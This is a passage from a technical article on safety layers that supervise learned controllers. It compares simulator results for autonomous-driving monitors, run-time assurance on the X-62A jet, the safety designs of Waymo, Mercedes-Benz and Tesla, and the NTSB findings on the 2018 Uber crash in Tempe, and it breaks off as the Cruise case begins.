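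### Fewer collisions and more delay

| | Familiar, without layer | Familiar, with layer | Unfamiliar, without layer | Unfamiliar, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Harmonic mean | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

On the unfamiliar routes, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found that collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of runs, those with static objects from 15.0 to 7.7 percent, and those with vehicles from 4.7 to 3.3 percent. They ran each set of 100 routes three times, so the pedestrian figures correspond to 19 and 9 runs out of 300. Chance could explain part of a difference that small, but the increase in successful runs, from about 212 to 244, is more convincing.

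The car also became slower. The share of runs with a minimum-speed infraction, which CARLA records when a car fails to keep up with nearby traffic, rose from 72.3 to 92.0 percent. Timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that the driving score undervalues the layer because it penalises a stalled car and a crash in much the same way. They want benchmarks to treat the two as different kinds of outcome. But the scoring also leaves out much of the layer's downside. Fail2Drive follows Bench2Drive's rules, which, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, ignore minimum-speed infractions in both the driving score and the success rate. Under CARLA's standard rules, driving too slowly can cut the driving score by up to 30%.

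Whether the layer is worth using depends on how often a car meets unfamiliar hazards. On Bench2Drive, it reduced TransFuser v6's success rate from 99.0 to 94.8 percent, which is about 4 extra failures per 100 routes, but it prevented about 11 failures per 100 on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes. At those rates, the layer would improve overall success only if more than about 28 percent of routes were unfamiliar. This calculation counts timeouts and crashes as equally bad. If a crash is much worse, the layer is worth using even when far fewer routes are unfamiliar.

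The delay comes partly from false alarms and cautious margins, and partly from the layer's inability to produce a better plan than the network's. In one run, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. The layer stopped the car and prevented a collision, but the network never produced a safe plan, so the run timed out.

A badly designed safety layer can do more harm than good. Li and colleagues tested an emergency brake that acted whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at current speeds. It braked for so many false alarms that the car repeatedly stopped and blocked its route. The driving score fell from 32.5 to 22.0, and the penalties for infractions increased. In another test, they added a monitor whose software also capped steering and throttle at all times. The monitor detected no violations in the 96 runs they logged, but the driving score still fell from 40.45 to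 35.74. They attribute the drop to the steering cap cutting short evasive manoeuvres. The steering rule in Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' layer carries a similar risk, although its limit depends on speed and is meant to apply only when the car would otherwise lose control.

### How far the layer is safe by construction

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the layer's corrections as "safe by construction", provided that the perception system detects the hazard correctly. They argue that every limit on u comes from a speed at which the car can still stop. This argument is weaker than the induction proof behind the Simplex architecture, which requires the backup to keep the car inside the safe set at every step.

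The red-light rule shows the gap. With the same numbers as before, a car travelling at 10 m/s reaches the boundary 12.5 m from the line, where v_stop is exactly 10 m/s. The limit on u is then zero, so the car may coast. A tenth of a second later, it is 11.5 m from the line and needs to brake at 4.3 m/s², more than the assumed 4 m/s². Under the rule, the car brakes lightly at first and harder as it gets closer. A buffer in the measured distance and a cautious value for a may well compensate, but Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do not prove that they always do.

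Perception is a larger problem, because the layer gets most of its information from the network it is supposed to check. Where it relies on the network's list of objects, it misses every obstacle the network misses. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault disables two components that should protect against each other's failures. As with Mobileye's two perception subsystems, a second check helps much less if it tends to miss the same obstacles as the first.

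The layer can help even when it shares the driver's perception, because a driver can detect a hazard and still drive into it. Gerstenecker and colleagues observed both planning and perception errors in TransFuser++, the previous version of the driver. On a blocked road, it correctly detected a vehicle but planned to continue at full speed. A layer that read its detections could have stopped the car. In another scene, the network missed an obstacle that was clearly visible in the lidar data, so the same layer would have had no detection to act on.

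The radar channel addresses the second kind of error by treating any solid object on the path as an obstacle, without having to recognise it. In one example from Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, TransFuser v6 accelerates towards the wall with the printed road. The photograph does not affect the radar, so the layer brakes.

But the radar channel is only partly independent. TransFuser v6 uses the same radar, so a broken sensor would affect both the driver and the layer. The layer also ignores radar readings outside a corridor drawn around the network's planned path. If that path leaves too little room around an obstacle, the narrowed corridor could exclude the obstacle. The paper also describes the radar input inconsistently. The text calls it "radar returns", while a figure caption lists "target velocity" among the values already computed inside the network.

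Radar cannot help with red lights. For that rule, the layer uses the network's scene map and object detector, and it restricts the car less when the network is less confident. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report no test with the radar channel switched off, so it is unclear how many of the avoided collisions are due to radar.

The comparison is also weaker because Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran only the guarded driver themselves and took the unguarded driver's scores from Fail2Drive's public leaderboard, where researchers submit their own results. Both versions used the same weights and test rules, but differences in hardware, software or random traffic could still have affected the scores. Those differences are unlikely to explain the 10.6-point rise in success rate, but could easily explain the one-point fall on familiar routes.

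### Other monitors on the same routes

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) presents a system that can suggest another manoeuvre as well as stop the car. It uses a separate detector with its own camera, lidar and radar. A rule-based check scores each path the learned driver proposes. If the check rejects them all, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, chooses from 15 manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The check must approve the resulting path before the car follows it.

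With a learned driver called SparseDriveV2, the system raised success on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes from 52.7 to 81.0 percent and on familiar routes from 74.0 to 85.7 percent. With BridgeDrive, a stronger driver, success rose from 75.0 to 85.3 percent on unfamiliar routes and hardly changed on familiar ones.

*AutoAgent0* also reports what each part of the system contributed with SparseDriveV2, averaged over both sets of routes.

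| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rule-based check, braking if it rejects every path | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected scene information as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well (full system) | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with the simulator's true scene data | 90.3% | 0.110 |

In the second row, the safety layer can only stop the car. It prevented nearly four fifths of the collisions, but the success rate fell slightly because many runs ended with the car stationary. Adding recovery manoeuvres solved much of that problem, but collisions almost tripled because a car that drives around an obstacle can hit something else. The last row shows that perception errors still lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points.

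Stricter checks also reduce collisions but cause more timeouts. In a smaller test on 34 routes, the strictest setting eliminated collisions and increased timeouts from 2 to 12.

*AutoAgent0* also compares the system with simpler monitors, all using the same driver and detector. One applied the RSS distance rules. Two used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly predicts how nearby objects will move and optimises the car's motion over the next few seconds. Another compared the scores the driver gave to its 32 best candidate paths. If many paths had similar scores, the monitor treated the driver as uncertain and sent it a request to slow down. The comparison used 80 pairs of routes, with one run per route.

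| Added to SparseDriveV2 | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 52.5% | 66.7 |
| RSS distance rules | 66.2% | 45.0% | 69.5 |
| MPC, speed only | 55.0% | 42.5% | 67.7 |
| MPC, speed and steering | 65.0% | 47.5% | 62.7 |
| Uncertainty monitor | 60.0% | 32.5% | 67.6 |
| AutoAgent0 | 82.5% | 85.0% | 80.7 |

All four simpler monitors reduced the success rate on both sets of routes. The result for RSS is not directly comparable with that of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, whose RSS-based layer increased success on unfamiliar routes, because their layer determined the final command. In the *AutoAgent0* comparison, a monitor's correction took effect only if it passed the rule-based check and scored higher than the driver's original plan.

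That condition mattered when animals crossed the road in front of the car. The RSS monitor correctly requested braking, but the driver's plan had a higher score, so the car kept going. Later braking came too late to prevent a collision. The scoring formula makes such an outcome quite likely. If a plan passes the basic checks for collisions and drivable road, its score is

(5T + 5P + 2L)/12,

where T is 1 if no collision is imminent, P measures progress and L is 1 if the car stays in its lane. A plan to stop immediately makes almost no progress, so it scores at most about 0.58. A plan to continue at 5 m/s or more scores 1 unless the check itself predicts a problem. Braking could therefore win only if the check also recognised the danger. A safety layer in the Simplex sense would not have to win such a comparison, because its refusal is final. The low success rate for RSS is thus weak evidence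 about distance rules that have that authority.

The uncertainty monitor failed in a different way when a pedestrian was standing in the lane. To avoid reacting to brief fluctuations, it acted only after three consecutive high readings. The readings rose but did not stay high long enough, and the car hit the pedestrian. The RSS monitor, the speed-only MPC and AutoAgent0 all avoided a collision in the same encounter because they used the pedestrian's detected position, whereas the uncertainty monitor used only the driver's own scores. Relying on those scores is another route to common-cause failure, because the uncertainty reading is low when the driver wrongly scores one dangerous path far above the rest.

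AutoAgent0's results depend on the simulator pausing while the vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre, which typically takes about 4.2 seconds. At 15 m/s, a real car would travel 63 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that the results do not show protection during such a delay, and that a real vehicle would need a separate low-level safety control running throughout.

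## Safety layers in real vehicles: the X-62A, Waymo, Mercedes-Benz and Tesla

A safety layer must work in real time because a moving vehicle cannot pause while its software chooses a manoeuvre. The US Air Force has flown such a layer on a fighter jet controlled by learned agents. Waymo uses one in its robotaxis, and Mercedes-Benz and the chip maker NVIDIA have built a car with two complete driving systems. Tesla relies much more heavily on a single end-to-end network. Most of what outsiders know about these designs comes from the operators' press releases, blogs and interviews, which omit many of the details needed for a proof.

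### The X-62A and its safety trips

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 modified so that its flight controls can imitate other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, some of them in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says that ACE algorithms went from flying simulated F-16s to a real one in less than three years. Shield AI was one of several companies that supplied agents. Its *Autonomy for the World* describes how it used RL to train its agents in millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents.

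The agents send their commands to a separate part of the flight control system, as if to a simulated aircraft, and have no direct access to the jet's control surfaces. A Lockheed Martin engineer calls this part a "sandbox for autonomy" in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Johns Hopkins APL, a university research laboratory, wrote the software that connects the agents to the aircraft and implements the training rules.

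A set of "safety trips" supervises the sandbox. According to The Air Current, the system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the jet and hands it to a safety pilot in the cockpit. Some trips enforce a flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft may fly, and others guard against collisions with the ground or another aircraft. Engineers replaced much of the jet's computing hardware and software in 2022 but left the core of this system unchanged.

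The trips work because they act well before the aircraft is in danger. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the test envelope lies inside the F-16's full envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. The exercise would also stop if Shield AI's agents went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. A jet diving at 500 feet per second from 10,000 feet above the ground has 20 seconds before impact, far more time than a car has 10 metres from a wall.

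In a dogfight the margin is much smaller. The X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could do little about a wrong turn in that time, so the team started with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose engagements.

AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, all against simulated opponents. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives a total of 21 flights for the campaign, including the dogfights with a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before the dogfights, so the true total may be slightly higher.

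The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, and the ACE programme manager said the same of the earlier flights. An official reported no violations of the training rules. These accounts do not give the number of times the automatic trips acted, so nobody outside the programme can tell how much of the safety came from the agents and how much from the layer beneath them.

### Changing the agent between flights

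Aerospace engineers call the use of such a layer run-time assurance. On the X-62A, its main practical benefit was that engineers could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly it again within hours. AFRL says this caused no airworthiness problems. Engineers sometimes swapped one agent for another in minutes. Across the 21 flights, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

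Conventional verification could not have kept up with changes to the agents. Hobbs and colleagues note that testing an autonomous controller thoroughly enough might take hundreds of billions of hours, and every change to the network could invalidate earlier results. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military aviation had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. The Air Force therefore never certified the agents. Its case for flying them relied on the safety trips and the safety pilots, which stayed the same when the agents changed. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

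The reasoning resembles the induction proof for the Simplex architecture, which also makes no assumption about how the learned controller chooses its actions. But the Air Force has published no proof that the trips keep the jet inside a safe set. Engineers trust the trips because they have worked for decades, as with the secondary flight controller in Sha's Boeing 777 example.

This freedom was useful because the team had to add limits as the work progressed. The early dogfight simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team had to add structural limits before the first flights. Pilots later complained that an agent closed in too fast when lining up a gunshot and suggested limiting its closing speed according to range. Shield AI's engineers built that constraint into the training before subsequent tests.

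Run-time assurance does not require a learned agent. In the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, the human pilot is the complex controller and ordinary software is the monitor. Hobbs (2021) recounts in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* how an F-16 was heading for the ground while an instructor shouted over the radio for the pilot to recover. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove properties of neural network control systems.

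### A layer with a theorem, flown on the same jet

The X-62A has also flown with Guardrails, a safety layer backed by a mathematical proof. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. Guardrails supervised a human pilot instead of an AI agent, and the pilot deliberately tried to break its limits.

Like PS2-RL, Guardrails counts a state as safe if a backup manoeuvre can bring the aircraft from that state to a safe condition without breaking a limit on the way. Here the backup is a level turn of 180 degrees. An aircraft at speed V and bank angle φ turns with radius

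R = V²/(g tan φ),

and the pilot feels 1/cos φ times normal gravity. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km and the load is 2 g. A jet flying straight at the edge of forbidden airspace therefore has to begin the turn at least 2.4 km away, and somewhat earlier because it needs time to roll. This distance plays the same part as the stopping distance of a car.

Guardrails then blends the pilot's command with the backup's. It simulates the backup from the current state and calculates h, the smallest safety margin along the way. The command that reaches the aircraft is

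u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh),

where β is a constant that engineers choose. Suppose the pilot asks to roll towards the boundary at 20 degrees per second and the backup asks to roll away from it at 10.

| βh | Backup's share, λ | Resulting roll command |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 18.5°/s towards the boundary |
| 1 | 37% | 9.0°/s towards it |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.8°/s towards it |
| 0 | 100% | 10°/s away from it |

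At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the backup has full control. Singletary and colleagues use this to prove that the aircraft in their model cannot leave the safe set, whatever the pilot commands. The blend avoids the sudden takeover of a safety trip. It also avoids calculating how the backup path changes with the state, which takes a lot of computation for a model with many variables.

In flight, the aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden airspace, but it exceeded the 4 g load limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had only capped the load command at 4 g, which is sufficient in the model because it describes the jet's response as a simple lag that never overshoots. The real jet's overshoot is a mild version of the wet-road error, and they say that a lower cap or a better model would remove it.

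The model also leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a single point. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more authority would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

The earlier *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) added a related layer to a neural network controller trained by RL, in a simulation of the X-62A built from flight data. The layer had to supply an evasive manoeuvre when the network flew towards another aircraft. The simulation combined a learned agent with a provable layer, whereas the published flights have tested learned agents with conventional safety trips and a provable layer with a human pilot.

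*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Test Pilot School also tested "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler). The Air Force has not said how these rules work. In July, DARPA (2026) reported AI-controlled flights of standard F-16s with an added autonomy kit. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control, and the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged.

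### Waymo's learned safety layer

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so a safety layer cannot hand control to a driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes "an independent onboard validation layer" that checks every trajectory the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic law. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this arrangement "non-negotiable" for expanding driverless service safely.

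A few lines of ordinary code can check whether a trajectory is physically possible. Suppose a trajectory takes a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 10 m/s. The tyres have to provide a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 10²/20 = 5 m/s². If the wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car cannot follow the trajectory, and the code can reject it.

Waymo's layer, however, is at least partly learned. The company describes it as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that incorporates RL and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The classic argument for a safety layer is that engineers can trust the check because it is much simpler than the controller it supervises. A learned check may be independent of the driver, but it lacks that simplicity.

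How a learned part affects a safety proof depends on what the part does. If the car may follow a trajectory only when a fixed rule and a network both accept it, the network can only add refusals. Suppose engineers have proved that every trajectory the rule accepts keeps the car in the safe set, and that the backup is always available. The proof then holds even if the network is badly wrong, and the network's mistakes can at worst stop the car unnecessarily.

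Now suppose the network can also relax a rule. Waymo's example of a scene that calls for reasoning is a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. The officer may wave a car across a solid line or through a red light. A fixed rule would forbid this, so something has to recognise the officer's signal and permit an exception. If a network does this, its mistakes can let through a trajectory that the rule would have blocked. The induction step then requires a proof that the network never grants the exception wrongly, which is difficult for the same reason that specifying a pedestrian in terms of pixels is difficult.

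Waymo does not say which of these arrangements it uses or whether a conventional program has final authority over the physical limits, and it does not publish a proof for the layer. For the learned parts, the realistic evidence is statistical, and the important figure is how often the layer misses a dangerous trajectory that the driver has actually proposed. Suppose the driver proposes one every 100,000 miles. A layer that misses one in 1,000 of these would let one through every 100 million miles. If the two systems tend to misread the same scenes and the layer misses one in ten, it would let one through every million miles.

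A learned safety layer may still intervene more sensibly than fixed rules, though with a weaker guarantee. The rule-based layer on TransFuser v6 prevented collisions but often left the car stationary, and a robotaxi that stops for every unusual situation blocks the road. Traffic law also has many exceptions that programmers would struggle to list. Waymo similarly says that the many specialised modules in the industry's early software became impossible to maintain at scale.

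The August account does not specify whether the validation layer has its own sensors or computer, how often it intervenes, or what the car does after a refusal. Waymo's 2021 safety report described a second computer that could bring the car to a safe stop, and a backup collision-avoidance system that monitored the road ahead and behind. The company has not explained how the validation layer relates to these systems.

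### Two drivers in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which contains two driving systems, or stacks. NVIDIA describes an end-to-end stack for the main driving task and a "parallel classical safety stack". The end-to-end stack runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in video and produces reasoning in words and a driving plan. On its product page, NVIDIA says the safety stack has its own safety-certified perception and planning.

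A third component connects them. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls it a "policy and safety evaluator". Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in his January 2026 keynote at the CES trade show that the evaluator lets Alpamayo drive when it is confident about the situation and otherwise returns control to the classical stack.

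The evaluator chooses which of two complete drivers should control the car, rather than filtering single actions. The backup can therefore follow the lane, pass a parked van and finish the trip instead of only braking. This might avoid many of the timeouts that a braking-only layer caused in simulation.

Switching between drivers can be unsafe even when each driver's plan is safe. Suppose the end-to-end stack accelerates to merge ahead of a lorry, and the evaluator hands over to the classical stack halfway through. The classical stack might have waited behind the lorry, but it now has to continue from a position its own plan would never have led to.

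A proof would need the evaluator to hand over while the classical stack can still recover, which is Sha's condition for the Simplex architecture. A rule based on confidence alone might not meet that condition. Suppose the car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 m/s and the classical stack can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 33.3 metres to stop. If the end-to-end stack remains confident until the lorry is 30 metres away, the car hits the lorry at 6.3 m/s. An evaluator that also checked the stopping distance would have handed over in time, if the classical perception had detected the lorry. NVIDIA has not published the evaluator's rule, so it may well include such a check. The company also says that its safety system, Halos, keeps the vehicle within defined limits, which suggests that it does some filtering as well as selecting between the stacks.

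The second perception stack could reduce common-cause failures, because a lorry that the end-to-end network overlooks may still appear in the classical stack's list of objects. But both stacks would miss the lorry if they shared a camera and low sun blinded it, and NVIDIA does not say in these accounts which sensors each stack uses. "Safety-certified" also means less than "proved safe", since a certificate usually covers how engineers developed and tested the software.

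The version in the CLA is Level 2 driver assistance, so a person must supervise the car continuously and remains responsible for it. Ola Källenius, the chief executive of Mercedes-Benz, calls it "level 2 plus". NVIDIA intends the same two-stack design to support Level 4, where no driver has to be ready to take over. The evaluator would then have to work without a human fallback.

### Tesla's case for one network

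Waymo warns that a pure end-to-end system risks "black box failures" that engineers cannot easily explain. Tesla comes closest to that design among large carmakers. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software reached customers in early 2024. In the release notes, Tesla said that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city driving.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, set out the reasons in October 2025 in a talk at the ICCV computer vision conference and a post on X. He argued that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. One of his examples is a large puddle on a narrow road. A car can drive through it or briefly use the oncoming lane. Most drivers would go around if the lane were clearly empty, but a rule against entering it forbids this. A programmer who wants to allow it has to decide how much risk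 is acceptable to avoid the puddle, and then make similar decisions for thousands of other situations.

He also objected to separating perception from planning. In another of his examples, a driver should wait for birds that want to cross the road but go around birds that are just sitting on it. If the perception module passes on only "bird, 20 metres ahead, stationary", the planner cannot tell which kind it is facing. In an end-to-end system, training can adjust the whole network so that the useful details reach the final decision. A fixed network also takes about the same time for every frame, whereas a planner that searches for a path can slow down in a crowded scene. Such delays can be serious, as with Wang and Althoff's safety layer, whose check took longer than the time available.

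Tesla objects to extra sensors on similar grounds. Elon Musk argued in August 2025 that radar and lidar can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which sensor to use when their readings conflict with the cameras'. Any car with two independent systems needs a way to resolve such conflicts. NVIDIA's evaluator does this, and a wrong choice could cause a crash even when one system had planned correctly.

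The simulator experiments partly support these arguments. The rule-based layer lowered TransFuser v6's success rate on familiar routes, and Li and colleagues' emergency brake made their driver worse overall. If the learned driver is already very good, even a small rate of false alarms can do more harm than the layer prevents. Engineers who work on one network can also put all their effort and computing power into improving it.

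But the puddle example counts less against a layer that enforces only physical limits than against one that enforces good driving in detail. A layer that enforces only physical limits would let the car enter an empty oncoming lane, and would block the move only if a vehicle were coming and the car could not get back in time. It needs no rules about puddles, although it does need reliable perception.

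Some checks remain around Tesla's driving network. Elluswamy said that the network can also produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space. These help engineers find mistakes, but he described no separate component that uses them to reject a plan. Tesla lists automatic emergency braking as a separate feature in its owner's manuals and warns that it is designed to reduce the severity of an impact, not to avoid one. It is therefore much weaker than a backup policy that keeps the car in a safe set. It also depends on the car's cameras, and Tesla does not say how much software the braking feature shares with the driving network. In 2019, Tesla presented the two processors in its car computer as protection against a hardware failure. If both ran the same network, comparing their outputs would expose a faulty chip but not a bad plan, because both would produce the same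 plan.

In privately owned Teslas, the main independent check is the driver, whom Tesla requires to supervise the system at all times. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could stop it, and in January 2026 Tesla started offering some rides without one. What else checks the network matters much more on those rides, but Tesla's public explanations of the design do not cover it.

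### Independence, checks and fallbacks compared

| | Sensors used by the check | Software | Kind of check | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A | Not disclosed | Separate, in use since the late 1990s | More than 200 fixed limits | Automatic stabilisation, then a safety pilot |
| Waymo | Not disclosed | Separate, partly learned | Physical limits and traffic law, for every trajectory | Not disclosed for this layer |
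| Mercedes-Benz CLA | Not disclosed | Second perception and planning stack | Evaluator chooses between stacks | Classical stack, then the driver |
| Tesla | Same cameras for emergency braking | Emergency braking is a separate feature; overlap not disclosed | No separate check of each plan described | Driver; not disclosed for rides without staff |

The X-62A comes closest to the classic design, with a check that has no learned components and stays the same when the agent changes. It also operates in the easiest conditions, because the Air Force can choose the weather and the airspace, and the jet has a trained pilot on board and thousands of feet in which to recover. A car in a city has none of these advantages. Holding steady for a few seconds is a sensible backup for a jet high above the Mojave Desert, but not for a car in the middle of a junction.

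A driverless car needs a safety layer that understands more of its surroundings, because nobody is there to correct the layer when it wrongly refuses an action. Waymo uses a learned model in the check itself, and NVIDIA has given the backup a full driving system. Mobileye has kept a written distance formula, which is easier to reason about but depends on assumed values that other road users may not stay within. These designs probably all make the vehicle safer than its learned driver would be on its own. For the three cars, the companies have not published how often their checks override the learned driver, or how many of those overrides were necessary.

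## Crashes and stoppages where the safety layer was absent or went wrong

Crash investigations can show, second by second, what a car's driving software did. In 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo with its built-in emergency braking off, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. In 2025, Waymo robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut, although each car had a sensible reason to stop.

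### Uber in Tempe: nothing left to brake

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's own automated driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car had approached at about 44 mph (19.7 m/s) with one test operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified the woman up to the moment of impact.

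| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
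| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and gradual slowing |

The sensors detected her in time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, which showed that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle would travel along its lane.

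The recorded speeds show that the car lost its last chance to stop between 1.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact. At 1.5 seconds, it was about 28 metres from the point of collision. Uber's software could command braking of up to 7 m/s², which would have stopped the car in 27.4 metres if the brakes had responded at once, so the car was at the edge of its safe set. The software planned to steer instead, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. By then the car was 22 metres away and needed almost 27 to stop.

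A safety layer of the kind described earlier would have checked whether the car could still stop if the object moved further into the lane. This check needs the object's position and a limit on its speed, but not its classification. It would also make the car brake for many cyclists riding normally in the next lane. Engineers could avoid those false alarms by assuming that cyclists keep to their lane, as in the traffic rules that Wang and Althoff added. But that assumption was wrong in Tempe, so a layer that relied on it might have let the car continue.

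### The one-second delay

Uber had deliberately limited emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

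After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The delay was not the only problem. The following estimates assume that braking began 1.2 seconds before impact and that the brakes responded immediately to every command.

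| Braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², increasing by 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², increasing by 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because under Uber's limits the braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the second limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed emergency braking to soften an unavoidable impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. A car can stop from that speed in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software can wait much longer before it has to brake.

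### Volvo's braking and the human backup

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which used a camera and radar to detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

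Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided a collision in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to get out of its path. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the system's stated range for pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also recreated the crash with a standard XC90 and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

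Emergency braking of this kind comes with no proof that it will prevent a crash. But it was a separate check with its own way of detecting people, so it did not depend on Uber's changing classifications. By December 2018, Uber and Volvo had also solved both technical problems. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies had agreed when each system's braking command would take priority.

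With Volvo's system off, the only backup was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

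Uber had weakened this backup about five months earlier by cutting the crew from two people to one. The NTSB also cites research showing that people become worse at monitoring a machine as its failures become rarer. A human backup may therefore be least attentive when the learned driver is good but not yet good enough to drive alone.

### Cruise in San Francisco: a fallback that did harm

On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which had nobody on board. Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent and published it with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). The review is an appendix to a law firm's report, and that law firm's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors (Smith, 2024). Koopman (2024),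 in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two documents and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

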